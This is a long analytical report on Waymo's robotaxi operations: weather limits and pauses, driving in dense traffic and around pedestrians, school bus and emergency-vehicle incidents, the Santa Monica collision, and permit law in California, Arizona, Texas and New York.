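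Tens of thousands of miles is enough to find many problems and train software to recognize slush, but far too little to measure how often the cars would crash, because human drivers typically go hundreds of thousands of miles between police-recorded crashes. That distance is also less than a thousandth of the 100 million driverless miles that Waymo cites as the experience behind its sixth-generation system, almost all driven where snow is rare. Waymo gives no figures for how far its sensors can detect a pedestrian in falling snow or how often a car lost its position on a snow-covered street.

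The sixth-generation hardware deals most directly with blocked sensors. An automatic system cleans and heats them so that a car doesn't have to pull over whenever slush hits a lens. The hardware has 13 cameras instead of the previous generation's 29, and four lidars instead of five. That leaves fewer sensors to heat and clean, but also fewer spares if some become blocked.

Waymo writes that its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that its cars slow down and brake and accelerate more gently when they detect poor traction. These adjustments are essential because a car at 25 miles per hour needs more than twice as far to stop on packed snow as on a dry road. A car can measure grip by comparing its wheel speed with its actual speed, but only for the road already under its tires. The cars also share their measurements with the rest of the local fleet, so one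 that slips on a bridge can warn those behind it, although the first car to reach the ice gets no warning from the fleet.

Denver is the first real test of Waymo's winter driving with public riders. The service opened there on September 1, 2026 (Blyn, 2026, *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver*). The city gets roughly 50 inches of snow in a typical year, and March is often the snowiest month, so a quiet autumn would be weak evidence that the service can handle winter. Waymo promised "clear guidelines" on when its cars would operate in local conditions, but its account of winter driving doesn't include any, so Denver residents can't tell from it whether rides will be available in two inches of snow or ten.

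The same account lists Detroit and Washington alongside Denver as snowy cities where Waymo's operations were growing. Neither Detroit nor Washington had passenger service at the start of December 2026. Detroit has long stretches below freezing, when batteries charge more slowly and heating the cabin reduces range. Washington gets much less snow, but its temperature often hovers around freezing, so slush can turn to ice overnight. Doing well in Denver's dry, sunny winters wouldn't show that the system can handle conditions in either city.

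### The dispute over weather pauses

Waymo presents its pauses as responsible, telling the Miami Herald that it makes "proactive decisions" to suspend service as part of being a good neighbor. An ODD is supposed to lead to pauses, since an operator that never paused would either have cars that can handle anything or be ignoring its cars' limits. Human drivers often ignore their own limits, and more than half of Americans who drown in floods do so after someone drives a vehicle into the water.

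This defense fits some of the pauses better than others. Before Thanksgiving, Waymo withdrew its cars ahead of the storm. In Atlanta, and in San Francisco on November 18, it withdrew them after cars had become stuck, which shows only that the company recognized its limits once its cars had exceeded them. Judging whether an operator respects its limits requires comparing them with the time of each pause, and Waymo publishes no thresholds for rain or flood risk.

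Critics can also cite Waymo's own account of winter driving against the company, since it opens with the point that riders need reliable transportation most when the weather is bad. If storms shut a service down on 18 days a year, it would be available on 95 percent of days, but on none of the days when walking or waiting for a bus is hardest. Knudsen got home from the third flood in an Uber with a human driver, who reached her in about 20 minutes.

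That driver may have been taking a risk that Waymo was right to refuse. But the ride also shows why pauses have done limited harm so far. Robotaxis are a small part of traffic, and when they stop, people can still find a human driver. A city that came to depend on robotaxis would lose that alternative during storms, when people need it most. Pausing is still clearly the right choice for a car that can't handle the conditions, but a car that could handle them would be much better.

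Deciding when and where to resume service will be harder after snow than after floods. Most street flooding drains within hours, but shaded side streets in Denver can stay icy for days after a storm, even when the main roads are clear. If Waymo waits for every street to thaw, it could lose a week of service to a single snowfall. It could instead resume service only on plowed roads at first and ask passengers to walk to the nearest one. To do this, it would change the cars' maps, as it did after San Antonio.

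## Traffic density, pedestrians and other road users

An operator can suspend service during a storm, but serving a busy downtown requires driving on crowded streets. A robotaxi encounters more people and vehicles per mile there, so it has more chances to make a mistake. It also drives more slowly, so a mistake usually does less harm.

Suppose someone crosses in front of the car twice a minute on a downtown street, but only once every five minutes on a suburban main road. At 10 miles per hour, a downtown mile takes six minutes and includes 12 crossings. At 45 miles per hour, a suburban mile takes 80 seconds and includes about 0.27. The downtown car therefore has 45 times as many encounters per mile, because people cross 10 times as often and the car spends 4.5 times as long on each mile.

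If a child runs into a dry road 15 meters (49 feet) ahead, a car going 25 miles per hour can just stop in time with a half-second reaction. A car going 45 would still be going about 41 when it reached the child. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian hit at 23 miles per hour has a 10 percent chance of dying, and one hit at 42 miles per hour a 50 percent chance. A dense district with slow traffic may therefore produce more blocked lanes and minor collisions per mile than a faster suburb, but fewer deaths.

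Slow traffic can still be dangerous. A line of stopped cars can hide a pedestrian until the last moment, and an ambulance may have no way around a robotaxi that stops in the wrong place.

### Predicting what people will do

The software tracks each pedestrian's position, speed and direction, and may also use clues such as which way the person is facing. The simplest prediction is that people will keep moving as they are. Someone walking at 1.4 meters per second toward a curb 2.8 meters away will reach it in two seconds. But the software also needs to predict whether that person will then stop, which may depend on the surroundings. For example, a bus about to leave from the other side of the street makes the person more likely to run across.

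Crowds make it harder for a robotaxi to plan its path. If each of *n* people at the curb has an independent probability *q* of stepping out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 1 percent, that is 1 percent for one person but 39 percent for 50. A robotaxi that required this total risk to be low would hardly ever move near a crowd.

In a dense crowd, a robot's planning software can judge every path unsafe and stop the robot. The roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the "freezing robot" problem in 2010. They argued that more accurate predictions for each person wouldn't solve it, because people in a crowd make room for one another. A planner that treats pedestrians as moving obstacles leaves out this cooperation. To account for it, a robotaxi's planner has to predict how pedestrians will respond to each thing the car might do, such as creeping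 forward.

### Yielding and asserting

A car that always waits for a large gap may wait a very long time. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random at a crosswalk without a traffic light, at a rate of *λ* per second, and the car needs a gap of *T* seconds. A standard formula in traffic engineering gives the average wait:

wait = (*e*^(*λT*) − 1)/*λ* − *T*

| Pedestrians per minute | Average wait for a 5-second gap | Average wait for a 3-second gap |
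|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 30 | 17 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 60 | 142 seconds | 16 seconds |

If a robotaxi waits for a 5-second gap between pedestrians, doubling the pedestrians from 30 to 60 a minute makes the wait eight times as long. At 60 a minute, accepting a 3-second gap reduces the wait to 16 seconds. Human drivers often shorten it further by edging forward until someone lets them through.

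But pedestrians in a crosswalk generally have the right of way, and edging forward can intimidate them. A smaller gap also leaves the car less room to stop if someone trips. Yielding too much is a problem too, because it delays the vehicles behind, which may include a bus full of passengers. Each operator has to decide how readily its cars should yield, and the best choice for a quiet street may be wrong for a busy one.

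Pedestrians may also learn to take advantage of a cautious car, as the urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 using game theory. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a pedestrian considers being hit 100,000 times as bad as waiting. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the driver fails to stop is below 1 in 100,000. If that chance were 1 in 10,000 for a human driver and 1 in a million for a robotaxi, the pedestrian would wait for the human but walk in front of the robotaxi. A very reliable car could therefore end up moving slowly because pedestrians rely on it to stop.

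In a study published in 2016, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford University made a car look driverless by hiding the driver in a car-seat costume, then observed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. People generally dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. This is some evidence that people don't immediately exploit a driverless car. But the study was small and took place at one university, and habits could change once people meet such cars every day and know that they stop.

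### Local custom and authority

An ODD can include "many pedestrians" without specifying whether those pedestrians expect drivers to slow down for them. A person who steps off the curb in the middle of a block may be waiting for a gap in one neighborhood but about to cross in another. Double-parked delivery vans and cars waiting at a light can both look like a row of stationary vehicles, but drivers may need to cross the center line to pass the vans and shouldn't pass the waiting cars. The list of competencies that Shinde and colleagues proposed suits these differences better than a list of conditions, because the car needs to do something different in each case.

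The car has to recognize who is in charge as well as what they want, and recognizing who is in charge is even harder. A police officer's hand signal overrides a traffic light, but a bystander's wave does not. Clothing doesn't always distinguish them, since the officer may be in plain clothes and the bystander may be wearing a reflective vest. Sometimes nobody makes a gesture at all, as in the police traffic break on Interstate 280.

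Traffic law can also differ between states. On an undivided road with two lanes in each direction, Texas requires oncoming drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading children, but California does not. Passing the bus from the opposite direction could therefore be legal in Los Angeles and illegal in Austin, even though an ODD might describe the two roads identically.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

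On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo identifies this as the first known event caused by a fault in its software.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After this change, cars waiting for a school bus sometimes began to determine that they were blocking it and drive on to clear the way, even though children might be crossing.

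Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved a fix on October 30, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by November 17. The new software no longer puts avoiding an obstruction ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo filed the recall on December 10. It linked 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and reported no collisions.

Austin's school district had documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district's lawyer found it alarming that five of the 19 came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software updates. Those five are weak evidence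 that the fix failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17.

Later violations are stronger evidence. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, though Education Week (2026) gives 23. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving when children usually travel to and from school, and NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so. Waymo's cars were evidently still on the road at those times, because one passed a school bus at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12.

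The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed that incident from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

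The software had correctly stopped the car and sent the right question to the human assistant, who answered it incorrectly. Changing the car's priorities could not have prevented this. One safeguard would be to keep the car stopped while its own sensors still detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. The car would occasionally wait too long, but that is a minor drawback when children may be crossing.

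Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so Waymo's software wasn't unusually bad for that street. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. That could well be true, but human drivers are a low standard if so many of them ignore the law.

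NHTSA opened a new investigation on November 6, 2026, to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA didn't give the total, but at least 14 of Austin's violations had happened by November 5 of that year, so at least 15 incidents must have happened after November 17, for a total of 29 or more.

A majority doesn't prove that the fix made no difference, because the fault had existed for only about two months before Waymo corrected it, while the period since then covers almost a year and a growing fleet. According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. Schools were open for several of those months, so this is a good sign. But a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, especially if the bus has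 no camera.

The software fault probably doesn't explain every earlier violation either. Atlanta's schools told Education Week that they had recorded nine since May 2025, which suggests that at least one came before the August release. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of such events, so some apparently predated it.

Traffic density had little to do with any of this. On East Oltorf Street the weather was clear and the car had already stopped. It had to stay stopped until the bus turned off its signals, as it would on an empty country road.

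### Ambulances and fire engines

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless systems about "a recent, disturbing trend." NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that lacks a necessary ability even though nothing has broken. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", so a city ODD has to include them.

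The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as the obvious target. It also noted that NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation. Morrison expected developers to present their solutions in meetings the agency would schedule by the end of the month. He mentioned NHTSA's enforcement powers but set no penalty.

Waymo's own figures support Morrison's point about edge cases. Waymo (2023) estimated that its cars met an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles. A company spokesperson later put the number at 50,000 a week in California, according to *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, an article on the little-known site Live in the Future. Hubbard's data imply that Waymo drove about 2.5 million miles a week in the state in the third quarter of 2026, which would mean about one encounter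 every 50 miles. Waymo may have counted differently each time. But even if its cars handled 99.9 percent of 50,000 encounters well, about 50 a week would go wrong in California alone.

Most encounters with emergency vehicles are simple because the car only has to pull over and let them pass. In dense traffic, there may be nowhere to pull over. A human driver might then roll into the intersection on a red light or put two wheels on the sidewalk to make room. A robotaxi that obeys its ordinary rules will stay where it is, which protects its passengers but blocks the emergency vehicle.

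Askhoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, a repost of a WIRED article, describes what city officials told NHTSA in spring 2026. San Francisco's fire chief said that Waymo's cars were "frequently now blocking our fire stations" and that "their default is to freeze." Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said the cars were getting worse at some things they had previously improved on. A larger fleet may account for some of the blocked stations, even if each car drove as well as before, but Carroll and the fire chief both described changes in how the cars behaved.

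The same problems occur in much less dense cities. In Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, and police said the cars often didn't respond to hand signals, according to AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*. In Dallas, a self-driving car partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in late May, according to local media reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch count of at least six incidents through March in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo car themselves. In one, a police officer was responding to a mass shooting.

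Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had confirmed on a closed course that its cars could recognize officers' instructions and handle accident scenes. Two years later, Waymo recalled its software over how its cars follow police hand signals at intersections. A closed-course test can show that a car is able to follow a signal, but not how often it will do so on a rainy night when the officer is also shouting at someone else.

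Density makes blocked ambulances more likely, because crowded streets have more emergencies per mile and less room for cars to get out of the way. But the incidents in Austin and Dallas suggest that the larger problem is missing skills. The cars need to recognize an emergency scene, follow instructions from the people in charge of it, and move when stopping would do more harm. Remote assistants can help with some of this, but a two-minute delay can matter to a patient in an ambulance.

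A San Francisco supervisor has called for fining operators whose cars delay emergency responders, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Fines would give operators a reason to measure how long their cars block responders, which is more useful than counting incidents.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five vehicles lined up at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front.

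The Waymo car was going 17 miles per hour. It braked but hit her near its right front headlight, which means she had already crossed most of its path. She fell, then walked to the curb. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. Unlike the Cruise car in 2023, the Waymo car stopped almost at once and stayed there until a remote assistant, who had called 911, directed it to the curb.

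NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, reports that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's account is probably more accurate because it draws on video from both the school and the car. In both accounts, a large vehicle hid her from the robotaxi until she was close.

Waymo says its robotaxi slowed to under 6 miles per hour before it hit the child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If so, braking had removed almost 90 percent of the car's kinetic energy. Waymo also estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

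That comparison covers only what happened after she appeared. NHTSA is also asking whether the car should have been going more slowly, given the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles nearby. Driving slightly slower might have prevented the collision. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping completely from 15 takes only 15² = 225. With the same reaction time and braking force, a car going 15 would therefore have stopped before reaching her, provided the real car hit her at 8 miles per hour or less.

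The limit on that stretch was 25 miles per hour, but the crash happened only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone. The car was within the limit when she appeared, and the NTSB has not yet published how fast it was going inside the slower zone. An attentive parent driving past a school at drop-off time might have stayed slow for another 40 feet, though plenty of other drivers would have sped up.

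Density played a larger part here than in the school bus violations. The street was crowded for a short time each morning, and the line of cars hid the girl. The car seems to have reacted quickly, and its low speed limited the harm. But it may not have treated a line of cars outside a school as a place where a child could run out. If NHTSA finds that it did not, Waymo could respond by lowering the car's speed near schools at certain times, without improving its sensors.

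### Are dense cities too hard?

High population density does not by itself keep robotaxis out of a city. San Francisco has about 18,600 residents per square mile, six times as many as Phoenix, and Waymo has offered driverless rides to everyone there since 2024.

Waymo says its cars have one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers do, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The company calculated that figure itself and combined several cities, but it would be difficult to achieve if the cars often hit people in San Francisco, where Waymo does a large share of its driving.

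However, injury rates leave out many of the difficulties of driving on crowded streets, such as a car freezing in front of a fire station without crashing. A CNN investigation, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), found that Waymo's cars may avoid many of the risks of human driving but create other problems, including disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

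San Francisco also can't show whether robotaxis would work in every denser place. Manhattan has about 75,000 residents per square mile, four times as many as San Francisco, plus a huge number of commuters and tourists. Waiting times at a crosswalk grow much faster than the number of pedestrians, so a car that yields comfortably in San Francisco could wait minutes at a corner in Midtown. Traffic lights would limit some of those waits by stopping the pedestrians. At other corners, the car would have to edge forward as taxi drivers do, without frightening anyone or breaking the law. Test cars with safety drivers could measure these waits before carrying passengers, but Waymo no longer has permits for such tests in New York.

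## Laws and permits in California, Arizona, Texas and New York

A robotaxi operator needs legal permission to use a street as well as a car that can handle it. The legal and technical limits can differ. New York keeps out cars that already drive without a human in other cities, while Texas lets each operator decide which streets its cars are ready for.

In the United States, a federal agency, NHTSA, regulates vehicles, and the states regulate driving, which includes licensing drivers and writing traffic law. Driverless cars come under both federal and state rules because the vehicle is also the driver.

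### Federal rules

NHTSA sets safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls, but it doesn't license human or software drivers. Recalls apply nationwide, so Waymo's correction to how its cars respond to school buses reached Texas and Georgia as well as California.

Many of the federal standards assume a human driver, so a vehicle without a steering wheel or mirrors may need an exemption. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year for one manufacturer. Zoox received an exemption on July 30, 2026, according to *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, from the newsletter The Road to Autonomy. The exemption didn't let Zoox charge for rides in San Francisco, because California decides that. Zoox's rides there stayed free, and it took its first paying passengers in Las Vegas.

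In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would have raised the limit in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year. It would also have stopped states from writing their own rules for the design and performance of automated vehicles. The Senate did not pass it. Members of Congress have proposed similar laws since, but the limit was still 2,500 when Zoox got its exemption. The 2017 bill would have left licensing, insurance and traffic law to the states, so it might not have allowed robotaxis to operate in New York.

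### California's two approvals

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether its operator may charge passengers. The manufacturer describes the car's ODD to the DMV, which issues a permit if it judges that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer needs new approval before adding any area to the ODD.

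The operator then sends the CPUC a passenger safety plan. This explains how passengers can find the right car, reach the company during a ride and get help if someone threatens them. The CPUC does not repeat the DMV's review of the driving. The commission itself rules on an operator's first application, but its staff can approve later changes that fit the existing rules. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of Waymo's four approvals:

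| Area | DMV approval | Waymo's filing with the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from filing to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before the filing | Dec. 12, 2022 | Aug. 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula | Jan. 11, 2024 | Jan. 19, 2024 | Mar. 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, San José | Mar. 17, 2025 | Mar. 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
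| More of Northern and Southern California | Nov. 21, 2025 | Jan. 28, 2026 | Aug. 14, 2026 | 198 |

The last expansion was by far the largest. It covered the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. It was slower than the two before it. Waymo took 68 days to file, and in May CPUC staff asked for more detail on how the company keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered within two weeks, so the request explains only part of the delay.

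Waymo is now allowed to charge for driverless rides in 18 counties, by Electrek's count. It opened in San Diego within weeks of the August approval. Sacramento still had no Waymo service at the start of December, though the city has been inside the approved ODD for more than a year.

The CPUC's published maps show only geography, but Waymo also describes the rest of its approved ODD in words. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes all road types, speed limits and hours of the day, as well as all rain and fog. Its only stated weather limit is that cars may not drive without a human when snow or ice is widespread on the road.

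This statement confirms that California had approved freeway driving at full speed, but it doesn't mention construction zones. Under Shakeri's permissive assumption that an ODD includes whatever it doesn't exclude, the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026 were inside their ODD.

"All rain" also includes the storms for which Waymo suspended its Bay Area service in November 2026. Waymo says it can change its cars' "operating parameters" at any time, for example by restricting them at certain hours or in certain weather. These parameters determine where the cars go on a given day, and the statement gives no values for them. Although California reviews the ODD, the one it approved is so broad that Waymo still makes most decisions about rain, crowds and difficult junctions. A narrower approval would be easier for outsiders to check, but Waymo would have to apply again whenever its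 software improved.

Tesla has neither of the approvals for driverless rides. Its Bay Area service has a human in the driver's seat and runs under the same charter permit a limousine company needs. Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director at the CPUC, said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service." Electrek notes that Tesla therefore doesn't have to file the quarterly reports the CPUC requires from Waymo and Zoox.

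### How California suspended Cruise

California can withdraw permission much faster than it grants it. On August 10, 2023, the CPUC approved paid driverless service throughout San Francisco for Waymo and Cruise. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its driverless fleet in the city at the DMV's request.

On October 24, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and deployment, effective immediately. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's passenger service. Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

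The DMV gave two main reasons, that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The agency said Cruise had shown DMV staff a video that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, later found that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that poor internet connections probably kept some regulators from seeing all of it. The employees knew about the dragging but didn't mention it.

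The case shows how much a permit system depends on information from the company it regulates. The DMV had no camera at the scene, so it needed Cruise's recording to learn that the car had moved a second time. A regulator can forgive a software error that the company explains and corrects, but it has more trouble supervising a company whose reports it can't rely on. That is probably why the dispute over the video did Cruise as much damage as the crash.

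California's order applied only in California, but two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, including in Texas and Arizona. Waymo made a similar decision after California's freeway ban in November 2026. A strict state can thus affect service in states that have taken no action. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

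### Arizona and Texas

Arizona doesn't review an operator's ODD. In 2018 Governor Doug Ducey issued an executive order that let companies run cars with nobody inside if they stated in writing that the cars met federal standards, could obey traffic law and could reach a minimal risk condition. The legislature passed a similar law in 2021. Companies must also give the state a plan for how police should deal with the cars. To charge for rides, they need the same kind of permit as ride-hailing companies such as Uber.

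These light rules are one reason Waymo could start early in Phoenix, but the state could still stop a company from testing. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, and Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later.

Texas began with equally light rules. A 2017 law allowed driverless cars on public roads if they complied with certain federal laws, were registered in Texas and carried a data recorder, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. In 2025 the legislature added a requirement that companies get authorization before carrying passengers or goods without a human driver.

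Texas grants the authorization based on the company's own statements. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles guide *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, an applicant must acknowledge that its cars are registered and insured and can obey traffic law, comply with federal rules, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. It must also certify that it has given the state police a plan for emergency crews. None of this requires the company to describe its ODD. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) explains that the authorization is free and never expires, and that the department must approve every complete application.

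Texas's authorization requirement took effect on May 28, 2026. A company commits a misdemeanor each day it operates without an authorization. Anyone can now report a serious safety concern through an online complaint form, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

Texas can also suspend or restrict an operator, but only in steps. The department must first determine that a car is unsafe and endangers the public, which under the law means that its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It then sends the company its evidence and a reasonable deadline for correcting the problem. If the company certifies a correction in time, its authorization stays unchanged. If it doesn't, the department issues a decision, and the company has ten days to ask for a review, which may take ten more days. The suspension begins only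 after that. The company can then demand a hearing, and if the state fails to hold one within 60 days, the authorization automatically returns.

If the Cruise crash had happened in Austin under this law, the pedestrian's injuries would have met the standard, but Cruise could have kept carrying passengers while it worked on a correction. In California, it had to stop the same day. However, the Texas department may immediately suspend a company's authorization if the company fails to supply an updated document, according to the Texas Senate Research Center.

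The standard also leaves out many cases, because TxDMV says it is unlikely to act unless serious injury has occurred or is likely. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin at least 24 times without hitting anyone. Each pass had a small chance of causing harm, so whether serious injury was "likely" depends on whether the department considers the passes individually or together. California's DMV faced much the same question about Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes, and it called the hazard imminent even though no car had hit a worker.

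The Texas procedure protects a company from losing its business over a misunderstanding and rewards quick corrections. NHTSA can still investigate and seek a recall. But in an emergency, the state depends on the operator to stop voluntarily, as Waymo did in San Antonio after the flood.

### What cities can decide

In California, Arizona and Texas, a city can't refuse robotaxis. Before Waymo arrived in San Diego, the local transit agency, which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, filed a protest with the CPUC asking for cities and counties to have a say in whether the service came to them. The agency cited the San Francisco power cut and argued that stopped robotaxis could block its tracks and that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade.

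The CPUC's staff rejected the protest without deciding whether those fears were justified. They could consider only whether Waymo's passenger plan met the rules, and the commission had already decided against local control. The DMV was responsible for safe driving, but it had already approved San Diego, so nobody was responsible at that stage for answering the transit agency's practical question about its trolleys. The staff directed such policy arguments to a separate proceeding on rules for all operators.

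San Francisco had lost a similar dispute over Waymo's permit. In August 2023, CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) approved Waymo's service because the application met the commission's requirements. SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, objected that driverless cars had already interfered with first responders more than 50 times and that the commission had set no conditions to prevent it. A court upheld the permit, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary of the ruling, *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*. The court considered whether the commission had followed its own rules, not whether those rules were strict enough.

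A good argument for deciding at the state level is that the Bay Area has about 100 cities, and if each could refuse robotaxis, a passenger might have to change cars several times between San Francisco and San José. The argument for local control is that cities run the buses and fire engines that a stopped robotaxi blocks. Cities could help decide where robotaxis wait or which streets they avoid during a parade without being able to veto the whole service.

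Cities may have more room to set their own rules in states that haven't settled the matter. Minneapolis was considering a rule in September 2026 that would require paid, licensed drivers to monitor autonomous vehicles, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026). If the driver had to sit in the car, the rule would remove most of the savings that make robotaxis attractive as a business.

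### New York's rules and Waymo's tests

New York State requires a human to operate every car and keep a hand on the steering wheel. In 2017 it relaxed the hand rule for approved tests. Each test needed permission from the motor vehicle commissioner, supervision by the state police, a licensed driver and at least $5 million of insurance, according to FleetOwner's *New York approves one year autonomous vehicle pilot program*.

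The program continued past its first year. In January 2024 the industry's lobby group, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2024), supported extending it to 2026. As of December 2025, the state still allowed only testing, with a licensed driver behind the wheel, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025).

New York City also requires companies to get a permit from its transportation department before testing an autonomous system there. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), which licenses taxis and ride-hailing cars, doesn't allow autonomous vehicles to carry paying passengers. Changing state law would therefore not open the city to robotaxis unless the state also overrode the city's rules, as California and Texas do.

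In August 2025, Waymo was the first company to get New York City's permit, which let it test up to eight cars with safety drivers. By its own account, it drove thousands of autonomous miles, submitted ten reports and met city officials more than 20 times. The permit expired at the end of March 2026. Waymo has since kept collecting data there with human drivers, according to Khalifeh (2026) in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*.

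### The governor's withdrawn proposal

In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies run a limited number of driverless taxis in New York State outside New York City. Applicants would have had to demonstrate local support and meet safety standards, according to Land Line's *New York tees up autonomous vehicle expansion as Texas races ahead*. They would also have had to get the state transportation commissioner's approval, pay a $1 million fee and prove they had at least $5 million in financial security, according to *New York hits the brakes on robotaxi expansion plan*. Buffalo or Albany could have chosen to take part.

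Hochul dropped the plan from her budget in February, before lawmakers had formally considered it. Her spokesperson said that "the support was not there to advance this proposal" (6sqft, *Hochul nixes robotaxis outside NYC*). Labor unions, safety advocates and the Uber-backed Independent Drivers Guild had opposed it. Two Bronx legislators, Karines Reyes and Luis Sepulveda, introduced a bill to ban robotaxis outright (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

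Other legislators have instead proposed a New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law*, that would allow fully autonomous vehicles without a human driver and set rules for licensing, insurance and crashes. The law would expire after a set period, which would give lawmakers a chance to reconsider it. The Assembly has a matching bill.

Uber reported spending $10.3 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, and Waymo reported $1.1 million, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026). But $9.1 million of Uber's money went to a group campaigning for changes to car insurance, so the gap is not evidence that Uber spent the difference on keeping robotaxis out. Uber also has reasons to want robotaxis, since it sells Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta.

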